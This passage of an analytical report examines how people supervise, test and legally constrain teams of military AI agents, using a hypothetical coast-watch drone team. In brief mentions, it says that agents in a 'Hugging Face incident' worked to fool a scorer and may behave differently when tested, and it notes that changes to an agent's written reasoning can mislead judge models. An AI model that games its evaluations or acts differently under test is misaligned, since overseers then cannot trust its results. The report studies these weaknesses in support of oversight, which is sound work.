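The overload was concentrated in the difficult periods. During the visitors' 35 minutes, when the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as it could, 16 per cent of the scores showed overload, compared with less than 5 per cent during the rest of that shift. The longest unbroken overload, four minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, while the radio network was failing and the commander was struggling to get orders through to 30 simulated vehicles. Evidently, 30 vehicles in trouble can be harder to supervise than 70 that are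 working. One commander recalled "flying blind" in another episode, when the vehicle positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date.

The claim about 100 robots needs qualifying because no commander working alone deployed 100 real vehicles in the shifts with workload data. The visitors' day total of 103 includes every vehicle used over two hours, some of them simulated. The team set out 140 real vehicles on the last day, but two commanders shared them. Simulated vehicles also never block one another's paths, and clearing blockages was a large part of the commanders' work with real ones.

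Both commanders had worked on the project for four years and helped develop the system. They also played video games for several hours a week, and the 2017 report by Barnes and colleagues lists gaming experience among the traits that consistently affect how well people work with such software. An ordinary officer with two weeks' training might do much worse.

The workload scores are also rough. The headset could not track eye movements, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload from a model of one person supervising one aircraft, although watching the display was probably among the commander's most demanding tasks. The noise meter failed during every shift, and random values replaced most of its readings. Most importantly, the study measured how hard the commanders worked, not how soon they noticed a vehicle doing the wrong thing. The vehicles' targets were printed markers that a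 simple camera program could read, so commanders rarely had to judge whether the software had identified a target correctly.

One person did not run the whole operation either, because others watched for safety hazards, changed batteries and restarted the network. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team that divided the human work into five roles. That team's commander planned the mission but did not directly command the swarm. The exercises show that one trained person can send dozens of robots on prepared tasks for hours, but not that the same person could catch the robots' mistakes.

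### Supervising software agents

A person who supervises software agents spends most of the time reading. If an agent takes 30 minutes to draft a plan and an officer needs 20 minutes to check it, her fan-out, the number of agents she can supervise, is 2.5. If she skims each draft in two minutes, it rises to 16, but she will miss most errors that are not obvious. In the last phase of DICE, agents may exchange a million messages in one mission, which would take a person more than eleven days to read at one second each.

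Richard and colleagues expect such agents to be harder to supervise because their reasoning is opaque, they adapt, and they delegate work to other agents. Each of these weakens the operator's understanding of what the system is doing, and delegation also speeds up the work, which leaves less time to step in. They also argue that an operator can learn how far to rely on a system only if its performance is stable enough to serve as a baseline. They do not assess how well people can supervise such agents, because that would take experiments with people, which their review of testing methods does not cover.

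Some evidence comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how programmers use its coding agent. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching for trouble. This may be sensible, but the figures don't measure how many errors they missed, and a programmer can usually undo a mistake.

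### When people trust the machine too much

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flying task. All participants had accurate gauges, and some also had an automated aid that usually warned them of important events. When the aid missed an event, the participants using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without an aid.

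Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a security task that involved identifying aircraft. Participants could change their answer after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most.

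This matters to armed forces because a short course on AI might move an officer from too little trust to too much. But the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone, so it cannot show that a course would have this effect. The participants were members of the public for whom a wrong answer had no serious consequences. Trained operators might be more careful, or less careful if they have become used to a system that is nearly always right.

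Explanations can help if they are short. In a 2017 report, Barnes and colleagues review Army experiments in which operators supervised a convoy while watching for threats around their own vehicle. A software agent suggested route changes. When the agent gave brief reasons, operators were less likely to accept bad suggestions, but superfluous information made their performance worse.

### The Patriot shootdowns

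Patriot is a US air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles, classifies them and can fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, although people had the authority to prevent both shootdowns.

On 23 March a battery classified a returning British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's crew thought they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen. In *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the UK Ministry of Defence found that the crew had about one minute to decide. They had checked for the signal that identifies friendly aircraft and received none. Their training had focused on recognising general types of threat, not on spotting false alarms. Some of their communications equipment was still in transit, so they had a poorer picture of the surrounding airspace. If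 they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

On 2 April a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system displayed a false ballistic missile track, and the crew received an order to bring the launchers from standby to ready. The order was meant only to prepare the launchers, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready.

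The crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire, but they relied on a wrong classification and had little else to check it against. Putting a person in the loop would have done little to help, because a person was already there. A better picture of the airspace might have saved the aircraft. The crew in April did not realise that readying the launchers would amount to a decision to fire. A clear warning that the system was in automatic mode might have prevented that mistake.

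The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. This would suit a heavy missile attack, but in the 2003 Iraq war Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the apparent missiles would be friendly aircraft. A crew who knew only that the system was 99.99 per cent reliable would trust each alarm far too much.

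### Three ways to supervise

A supervisor can approve each action, step in only when something seems wrong, or set limits beforehand and let the team act within them.

| Arrangement | Time she needs | Information she needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Enough to judge every request while the vehicle waits | The evidence for this action, the alternatives, and what happens if she refuses | Requests pile up, and she starts to approve them without looking |
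| Management by exception | Enough to notice, understand and stop an action before it happens | Which vehicle needs her, and how long she has | She misses the warning, or her veto arrives too late |
| Limits set in advance | Little during the mission, but a lot beforehand | A forecast of what the team may meet and where the limits will matter | A case that nobody foresaw |

If each of twelve vehicles sends a request for approval every four minutes and the supervisor spends 20 seconds on each request, she has no time left for anything else.

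*Management by exception* saves most of that time, but each veto has a deadline. Suppose a vehicle warns her 60 seconds before it acts. She needs 15 seconds to notice, 25 to understand, 10 to decide and 5 for her order to reach the vehicle, so she can stop it with 5 seconds to spare. If two warnings arrive together, her second veto comes about half a minute too late. Even under management by exception, the need to rebuild awareness cut the estimated number of aircraft one person could supervise by 36 per cent in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation.

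If she does not answer, nothing happens under approval, but under management by exception the vehicle goes ahead, so a jammed radio has the same effect as her consent. Missile defences sometimes work this way on purpose. The 2017 report by Barnes and colleagues describes how an operator can override the system until a critical moment, after which it fires by itself, because a late decision would be useless. For a team deciding whether to attack a truck, waiting is usually a better default.

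Only limits set in advance still work when the radio fails and take no more of the operator's time as the team grows. But a limit can become wrong within hours. An intermediate option is a *play*, a prepared response that the operator can call up during the mission with a single command. The Army has also tested a software agent that supervises the other machines and reports to the operator. The operator then receives fewer messages but depends on the agent to detect what matters.

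For most missions a mixture seems best. On the coast, the fishing zone would be a fixed limit, aircraft could swap stretches unless the commander objected, and any use of a weapon would need her approval. The level of control should depend on how much harm a mistake would do and whether she could undo it. Legal and policy requirements for the use of force may narrow her choice further. The mixture also has to leave her enough time for the decisions she keeps.

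### What the screen has to show

Suppose aircraft six detects a possible fast boat beyond its own stretch of coast. A message that reads "Aircraft six requests retasking. Accept?" tells the commander almost nothing. A more useful one would be:

> Aircraft six will leave its stretch in 70 seconds to check a boat. Radar shows the boat moving at 30 knots, but the camera has not confirmed it. Six's stretch will go unwatched for eight minutes unless aircraft five covers it, which it can do. If you do not answer, six will go. The last contact with six was 4 seconds ago.

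The supervisor can now see what the aircraft will do, how good the evidence is, what the move's drawbacks are, how long she has to respond and what will happen if she doesn't. The display should keep the radar reading separate from the aircraft's conclusion so that she can judge the evidence herself, rather than only agree or disagree with the machine. The time of last contact suggests whether a veto would get through. Once she sends one, the display should show separately whether the order has been sent, received and carried out.

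She also needs to know how a veto would affect the rest of the team. If she holds six back, another aircraft may go to check the boat instead and leave a longer gap. The April shootdown suggests that the display should also always show which actions the system will take without approval, and warn her before any command that would trigger one.

The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which Barnes and colleagues quote, required interfaces to be readily understandable to trained operators, give traceable feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These rules are sensible, but an interface could meet them without showing how much time is left or how old the data are.

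Showing an agent's uncertainty does not necessarily reduce operators' trust in it. In the experiments reviewed in the 2019 report by Barnes and colleagues, trust stayed the same or rose when the agent also showed its reasoning and its estimate of how likely its predicted outcomes were. But an agent can show too much. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams* points out that more data does not always mean more information, and that turning data into information takes time. Twelve messages as long as the one about aircraft six would be too many, so the software has to rank them. The commander can then miss a low-ranked problem as easily as one that was never reported, and should be able to open the full list.

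An armed force can test whether a display works by stopping an exercise without warning, blanking the screen and asking the commander, for example, which aircraft have lost contact, what aircraft six will do next and whether she can still stop it. The force can then compare her answers with the records. If she cannot answer for twelve aircraft, the force can try again with eight or let the team decide more by itself.

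## Can such a team be tested well enough to field?

Blanking the commander's screen tests the commander, but an armed force also has to decide whether the team of agents is ready. For that, it needs both good test results and a reason to think the team will behave on the real coast as it did in the tests.

### An assurance case for the fishing zone

An *assurance case* sets out claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument that connects the two. Engineers in aerospace, railways, the car industry and healthcare use them. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes assurance cases as hierarchies in which smaller claims support larger ones.

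Suppose the developers of the coast-watch team claim that no aircraft will enter the fishing zone during a six-hour watch. Each aircraft's autopilot starts to turn it away 300 metres from the zone, whatever route the planning software has requested. The developers then have to show that 300 metres is enough to keep the aircraft out.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Distance used |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft carries the correct map of the zone | Two people compare the loaded map with the chart | None |
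| The aircraft knows its position to within 30 metres | Flights with a second, more accurate receiver | 30 m |
| The autopilot reacts within one second | Bench tests | 35 m |
| The aircraft can then turn away, even with a strong wind behind it | Flight tests | 190 m |

The distances in the table add up to at most 255 of the 300 metres, so the aircraft stays out. This argument does not depend on how well the planner plans, because the planner is not in the table.

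Writing the case down also shows what it depends on. If jamming raises the position error to 400 metres, the calculation no longer holds, although every test result in the table is still true. The claim also covers only aircraft, because no autopilot can stop a surface vessel from drifting into the zone once its engine has failed. A vessel 300 metres away, drifting towards the zone at half a metre per second, will be inside in ten minutes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the top claim identify the software version, the tasks and the operating conditions, and that the case state which changes require new tests.

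Richard and colleagues worry most about cases that have claims and evidence but no sound argument connecting them. A report that listed these four successful tests without adding up the distances would not show that the aircraft stay out of the zone, even though it would look thorough.

### What 300 clean runs show

Testers could also run the whole watch many times and count how often an aircraft enters the zone. Suppose they complete 300 runs without a single entry. The true rate could still be above zero. If each run has the same probability $p$ of an entry, and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

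$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099.$$

If testers see no failures in about 300 independent runs, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent per run. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs.

A 1 per cent chance of entry per watch may still be too high, because a force that carries out 100 watches at that rate has a 63 per cent chance of at least one entry. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 clean runs, which would take a single team more than two years of six-hour watches round the clock.

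The bound also applies only to the configuration and conditions that the testers used. Suppose a fast boat fled into the zone in only 15 of the 300 runs. An aircraft is most likely to enter the zone in those runs, and even if all 15 are clean, the upper bound for such cases is 18 per cent. An enemy who learns of this weakness could send boats into the zone every time.

Runs may not be independent either. If the testers fly ten runs a day for 30 days, each day's runs share the same weather. In the extreme case, all ten would turn out the same way, so the testers would have 30 independent results instead of 300, and the bound would rise to 9.5 per cent. If the planner keeps its memory from one run to the next, the 300th run tests a somewhat different system from the first. Software agents may also behave differently because they are in a test, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did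 when they worked to fool the scorer.

### Eight assumptions behind the usual tests

In their review of August 2026, Richard and colleagues examined whether established testing methods suit AI agents in military command and control. They screened 26 documents, mainly from US, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then looked for what each practice assumes about the system under test, and found eight assumptions, which they sorted into four clusters:

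| Cluster | What testers assume |
|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can put bounds on the system's behaviour, specify its inputs, and list the other systems it will connect to |
| Stability | Repeated trials sample one steady process; results stay valid until somebody declares a change; the objective stays the same |
| Composability | A component behaves in the team much as it did alone |
| Supervisability | A person has the understanding, authority and time to step in |

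The review argues that AI agents weaken all eight, and illustrates this with fictional scenarios.

**Specifiability.** Testers save time by sorting behaviour into classes and testing one example from each. In one scenario, software recommends how to reassign military units. One recommendation moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and another removes the unit that screens the main force, an hour before that force goes into action. Both are "unit reassignments", so testers might test only the harmless one. A finer classification would separate these two, but the software can combine units and tasks in ways that nobody listed.

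**Stability.** In another scenario, software maintains a picture of the ships around a naval task group and passes it from one watch to the next. It passes on its own inferences without distinguishing them from observations, so a guess on Monday that a ship is a trawler could reach Wednesday's officer as a fact. The software's behaviour now depends on a memory that did not exist when the navy certified it, but no rule requires a new test because the version number has not changed. The navy could freeze the memory, but the software would then no longer carry new information from watch to watch, which is what the navy bought it to do.

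**Composability.** In a third scenario, separate agents plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance for a campaign, and an orchestrator combines their work. Each plan is sound by itself, but the plans may assume different positions and timings for the same forces. For example, the supply plan might deliver fuel to units at a bridge at noon, two hours after the strike plan has sent them elsewhere. Testing each agent separately cannot reveal this fault, because it exists only in the combined plan. Human planners would probably have found it by talking to one another, but the software has replaced those conversations.

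Testing the whole team is also difficult, because the number of combinations grows quickly with each added agent and variation between runs can hide real effects. The review cites an analysis in which the effects reported for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than that variation. It also cites an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, each of which produced them less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. The attacker chose that combination, so the figure does not predict how an ordinary planning team would behave, but it shows that combining two safe components can produce an unsafe system.

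**Supervisability.** In the last scenario, an officer decides whether to approve recommendations from the software that reassigns units. The approval rate rises if the software improves, but also if the officer stops reading the recommendations. The review suggests recording when officers reject a recommendation and why. Testers could also plant a few bad recommendations and count how many the officer catches.

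The review's evidence has clear limits. It relies on public documents, so it may miss secret programmes that have already solved some of these problems and good informal methods that test teams never publish. The researchers found the dozen experts they interviewed through personal contacts. Most importantly, Richard and colleagues run no experiment and infer the strain on the assumptions from the properties of AI agents. Their review therefore supports the conclusion that the public record does not justify broad claims about these systems, but it does not establish that the systems fail. It also excludes simple rule-based software, so its criticisms apply to a language model that plans the coast watch but not to the autopilot that keeps the aircraft out of the zone.

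Even so, parts of the inference have support elsewhere, for example in the experiments on inherited drift.

### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues propose ten claims for the first three clusters that an assurance case could try to support. They propose none for supervision, which the review does not assess.

| Cluster | Claim | What it could mean on the coast watch |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | The mission has stated bounds | The approval covers this coast, these vehicles and six hours |
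| Specifiability | Tests can recognise a bad sequence of actions behind a good result | An aircraft fails if it crosses the zone and comes back |
| Specifiability | Software checks high-consequence actions first | The autopilot refuses a route into the zone |
| Stability | Testers can distinguish a change from normal variation | They know how much the gaps between looks usually vary |
| Stability | They can find the cause of a change and judge it | Longer gaps come from a note about wind, which is correct |
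| Stability | Corrections reach everything they affect in time | A deleted false sighting disappears from every vehicle's plan |
| Composability | Testers can measure and explain how the team departs from results for single agents | Twelve aircraft leave gaps that tests of one aircraft did not predict |
| Composability | Testers can observe what agents send one another | They can read each bid and each boat report |
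| Composability | They can trace a failure to its origin and follow its spread | A wrong speed came from aircraft six and reached four others |
| Composability | They can detect new abilities or goals in the team | Aircraft start to wait for one another before they report |

The researchers think testers could recover part of the lost confidence through bounded missions, checks on whole sequences of actions, limits enforced during operation, and measurements of how much runs vary. These all depend on methods that are still maturing, and many of the methods appear only in preprints and have not been tested in command and control.

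The idea of a bounded mission comes partly from self-driving cars, whose developers declare the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may operate, then test it in a sample of those conditions. A force could declare wind speeds and hours of daylight in the same way, but an enemy will not keep to the declared conditions. The force must therefore also specify what the team does outside them, such as returning home if its position data become unreliable.

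Checking a whole sequence is easy when the rule is precise. Software can detect an aircraft that entered the zone for ten seconds by comparing every recorded position with the zone's boundary. Checking a planning agent's steps is much harder, because the correct next step is often a matter of judgement. Some researchers use another language model as the judge. In one experiment that the review cites, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised such judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. An enemy who can influence what the agent writes could exploit this. Richard and colleagues consider these judges better suited to sorting runs for closer inspection than to certification.

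To measure variation, testers give the planner the same order many times, starting from the same memory each time. Suppose the longest gap in the watch averages four minutes, with a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes, and a new version averages five minutes with the same standard deviation. With five runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.95 minutes, so the extra minute could easily be chance. With 50 runs of each, it is 0.3 minutes, and the new version is almost certainly worse. The force should also look at the worst runs, because the commander will get a single watch that could be worse than the average.

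### Limits that produce evidence

Enforcing a limit during operation prevents some failures, and the records show how often enforcement was needed. Suppose that in 40 of the 300 test runs, the autopilot had to turn an aircraft away from the zone once. The clean record would then suggest that the autopilot worked well, but not that the planner followed the limit.

Testers can examine the autopilot separately, using approaches to the zone that take minutes instead of six hours. If it turns the aircraft away in all of 3,000 approaches, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1 per cent. The planner heads for the zone in about 13 per cent of runs, so multiplying the two figures gives an upper bound of about one entry in 7,500 runs, which is much lower than 300 complete runs could provide.

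The multiplication is valid only if the 3,000 approaches resemble those on real watches. Suppose jamming corrupts the aircraft's position on one watch in a hundred, and the autopilot then fails whenever the planner heads for the zone. That alone would cause about one entry every 750 watches, ten times the calculated rate. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering such common causes.

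The aircraft can also monitor the assumption, for example by comparing its satellite position with an estimate from its speed and heading. It could move well away from the zone if the two disagree too much. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes recording whether such assumptions hold in operation, so that experience can strengthen or overturn a claim.

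For software agents, a checker can test each action a language model proposes before the agent takes it. The checker could enforce a rule such as "send no route to a vehicle without the commander's approval", but not "serve the commander's intent", because nobody can write that as a precise rule.

### Fielding in stages

Some evidence can come only from service, so Richard and colleagues regard the decision to field such a system as one that the force has to keep making. A plan for the coast watch could look like this:

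| Stage | What the team does | Before the next stage | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Plans real watches that a human crew carries out | Its plans respect every limit, and testers know how much they vary | A plan that breaks a limit |
| Small trial | Four vehicles watch home waters, and the commander approves each change of plan | The vehicles behave as they did in simulation | An entry into the zone, or a lost vehicle without a known cause |
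| Quiet coast | Twelve vehicles work alone within limits | The team finds friendly test boats and copes with deliberate jamming by its own side | A missed test boat |
| Contested coast | The same team works where an enemy may jam it | No further stage | Unreliable positions, or behaviour outside the normal range |

Fielding the team in stages limits the harm if a claim about it turns out to be wrong, but each stage provides evidence mainly about its own conditions. A hundred uneventful watches are weak evidence of how the team will perform under jamming, so the force should jam its own team to test this before an enemy does.

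To detect changes in memory, Richard and colleagues suggest that the force keep a frozen copy of the certified system and regularly run it on a sample of the live inputs. If the fielded planner produces different plans from the frozen copy, its accumulated experience is the likely cause. A person still has to judge whether the change is an improvement, since the planner may have learned something useful, such as where the wind is strongest. The frozen copy also helps reveal a slow decline, which monitors can miss if they keep updating their baseline for normal behaviour.

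Monitoring takes time to reveal a change. If the planner used to head for the zone on 13 per cent of watches and now does so twice as often, the force should expect this on about eight of 30 watches instead of four. That difference is only just large enough to distinguish from chance, and 30 six-hour watches take more than a week.

The force also needs to decide in advance what would invalidate old evidence. Obvious triggers for new tests are a new model, a new type of vehicle, a coast outside the declared bounds, and behaviour that differs from the frozen copy's by more than normal variation. If the force replaces one agent, Richard and colleagues would reopen the case for the whole team, because testing the new agent alone does not show how the others will react to it.

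Triggers work only for changes that somebody declares or a monitor detects. An expiry date on the approval covers other changes. For example, the approval might lapse after 90 days unless a named officer reviews the evidence and renews it. The 90-day limit would be a judgement, and one of the main unsolved problems identified in the review is how much change should prompt a new test or a withdrawal from service.

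US policy already contains much of this. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires programmes to set criteria that trigger testing after fielding, and to plan how they will monitor the system. Test organisations must also support ways to disengage a system that performs badly, return it to an earlier version, or switch it to a safer mode. But the manual, as issued, does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, and is to be updated once testing procedures for them mature.

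The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends assurance cases, limits enforced during operation, and testing after acceptance. It warns that AI components whose workings testers cannot inspect lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios". It leaves out decision aids that do not act physically, so a team of language models that only drafts options for commanders falls outside both documents, though other guidance may cover it. Agent Network, launched with a promise of rigorous testing, may be such a team.

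### Testing against the clock

One team running day and night would need 75 days to complete 300 six-hour watches. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) wants the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. The team could complete only 120 watches in that time, and by then another model may be due. Even if the team had no failures in those 120 watches, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 2.5 per cent.

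The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" the department must eliminate, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. It states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

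The case for speed is partly right. If an enemy changes its jamming every few weeks, a team that passed its tests a year ago may be useless, and a long wait to approve a repair leaves the fault in service. But a force can't weigh the risk of delay against the risk of skipping tests without knowing how often the new software fails, and testing is the best way to find that out before combat.

Some of the testing burden is avoidable. Three teams working in parallel could finish 300 watches in 25 days, and simulation could cover many more. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends test-safety rules suited to uncrewed systems, since a crash during a test does not endanger a crew in the same way. Developers can also agree beforehand on changes that need no new test. For example, the commander might be free to widen the buffer around the fishing zone but not to narrow it. Such agreements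 matter most during an operation. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams* points out that even a few minutes spent on assurance can be disruptive then.

Keeping the critical software separate probably saves the most testing. The guidebook recommends isolating it, and the strategy calls for systems whose parts the department can replace quickly. If a new planner arrives every month but the autopilot and vehicles stay the same, the argument for the fishing zone still holds because it doesn't depend on the planner. The claim that the team reports fast boats within two minutes does depend on the planner, so it needs new tests each time. Until those tests are complete, the force can run the new planner in the shadow stage while the old one continues the watch.

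## What may be delegated to the team under law and policy?

A team that passes every test may still not be allowed to do everything it does well. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, so what a commander may delegate depends on general rules about attacks, government policy and sometimes suppliers' terms. It also depends on the kind of decision, because a navigation error does far less harm than a strike on the wrong target.

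Suppose the coast watch now takes place during a war. Aircraft four and seven carry missiles, and the commander wants to stop boats from laying mines in the channel outside a harbour.

| Decision | Example | What a mistake can cost | What she could reasonably delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | Aircraft two covers a gap in the watch | A new gap, a collision, or an entry into a neighbour's airspace | Nearly all of it, within hard limits on where vehicles may go |
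| Sensing | A vessel points its camera at one boat and ignores another | Missing or misleading evidence | Most of it, if the vehicles also report where they did not look |
| Nominating a target | Software lists a boat as a probable minelayer | A false suspicion, which a person can still correct | The search and the proposal, with the evidence attached |
| Using force | Aircraft seven fires | Deaths | Little, and only within narrow limits |

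These decisions affect one another. If the vehicles photograph only the boats that the software has already flagged as suspicious, the commander will see plenty of evidence against those boats and little that could clear them.

### What the rules on attacks ask of a person

The main rules are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the basic rules on attacks as binding custom. The rules apply to the people who plan and decide on attacks, and they do not mention autonomy.

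*Distinction* means attacking only fighters and military objects, never civilians or civilian objects. An object is military if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A boat laying mines meets this test, but a boat dropping crab pots does not, and the two look much the same from the air. The commander can decide days ahead that minelayers are lawful targets, but whether a particular boat is laying mines has to be judged in the last few minutes before an attack. If the crew surrenders, the answer can change in seconds. A radar station is easier to judge in advance because its use will probably not change from one day to the next.

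*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law gives no formula for weighing mines against lives, so somebody has to judge. The commander can assess the advantage better than any aircraft can, and she can do it hours ahead. For example, sinking the boat matters more the night before a supply convoy arrives than the night after. But the expected harm depends on who is near the boat when the missile hits, which she may learn only at the last moment, if at all.

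*Precautions* include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians, and warning them where circumstances permit. Most of these are taken during planning. But an attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, and this duty lasts as long as anyone can still stop the weapon. A commander whose communications are jammed cannot cancel the attack, so she has to make sure before launch that the aircraft will hold fire if the relevant facts change.

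All three rules refer to "an attack", but the law does not specify how large one attack can be. Suppose the team sinks ten boats in six hours under a single order. If the whole watch is one attack, the commander judged it before she knew about any of the boats. If each sinking is a separate attack, no person judged any of them individually. This ambiguity matters less when the area is smaller and the period is shorter.

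States that have joined the Protocol must also review each new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States conducts such reviews under its own policy. A review can establish that a force can aim a weapon at a specific military target, but not that a particular attack is lawful. If a team learns, the lawyers must also decide when its software has changed enough to count as a new weapon.

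### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive's central requirement is that designers allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...".

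This wording doesn't require a person in the loop, and a commander might exercise all her judgement when she launches the aircraft. The word "appropriate" also allows for less judgement in the moment in a ship's missile defence than in a strike on a truck. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) and other outlets that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) took the directive as a sign that the department is serious about having policies and processes, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

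The main safeguard in the Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* is a review by senior officials, who must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt, including certain supervised defences against sudden attacks on ships and bases. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved.

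That rule is sensible, but someone has to decide each time whether the difference is substantial, and people may never think to ask when the change is in a planner's memory.

The definition is also hard to apply when several agents share the work. Suppose one agent finds a boat, another classifies it, a third assigns aircraft seven, and the autopilot releases the missile once the aircraft is in range. The team selects and engages a target, although no single agent does both. Officials who examined the agents separately might conclude that none is an autonomous weapon. CSIS's idea of counting the whole kill chain as one weapon would avoid this, but it requires an updated definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also favours an update over a rewrite. Officials could partly address the problem without changing the definition by treating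 the team as the "system" they have to review.

There is little public evidence of how the review works in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to undergo it. Either no proposed weapon had qualified, or officials had waived the review. The deputy secretary can waive most of it "in cases of urgent military need". In 2023 the department still would not discuss specific weapons. According to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver to the defence committees within 30 days, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. This requirement helps Congress more than the public, who still cannot tell whether the review is strict or rarely used.

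### A revision due in September 2026

The 2023 version of the directive apparently still applies, although it should have been replaced by now. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. No updated version appears to be public. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists the next steps towards the new command, which do not include revising the directive.

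The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives some idea of the requirements a new version must meet. AI systems have to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and controllable means that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A strict reading rules out a team that keeps fighting while its communications are jammed, because nobody can monitor it. The department could instead count limits loaded before launch as control, but then "controllable" would mean much less than the memorandum's definition suggests.

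In a letter, US senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. He warned that an adversary could manipulate hastily fielded systems to provoke an incident, and that the United States might lose access to bases or airspace as a result. He also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including from systems that only recommend targets, which is a serious question given the Patriot shootdowns.

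Other guidance has already moved towards more autonomy. In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV. The doctrine describes a shift from systems in which people initiate actions to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

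A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements may be true, because the doctrine's chapter is about the future. But the directive does not guarantee that a human will always be in the loop for such decisions, and the official's assurance depends on which decisions the department considers critical.

### What the UN talks produced

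Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November.

The parties agreed to develop an international instrument within two years but did not agree on whether it should be binding. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), a group of government experts will draft the instrument and recommend its legal status, and it could become a binding protocol. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding text was still possible.

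The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants a binding instrument that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. The effect on the team in the channel would depend largely on the wording. A missile aimed at a boat might fall outside the ban on targeting people, although it would kill the crew. A team that changed its behaviour during the mission could count as unpredictable.

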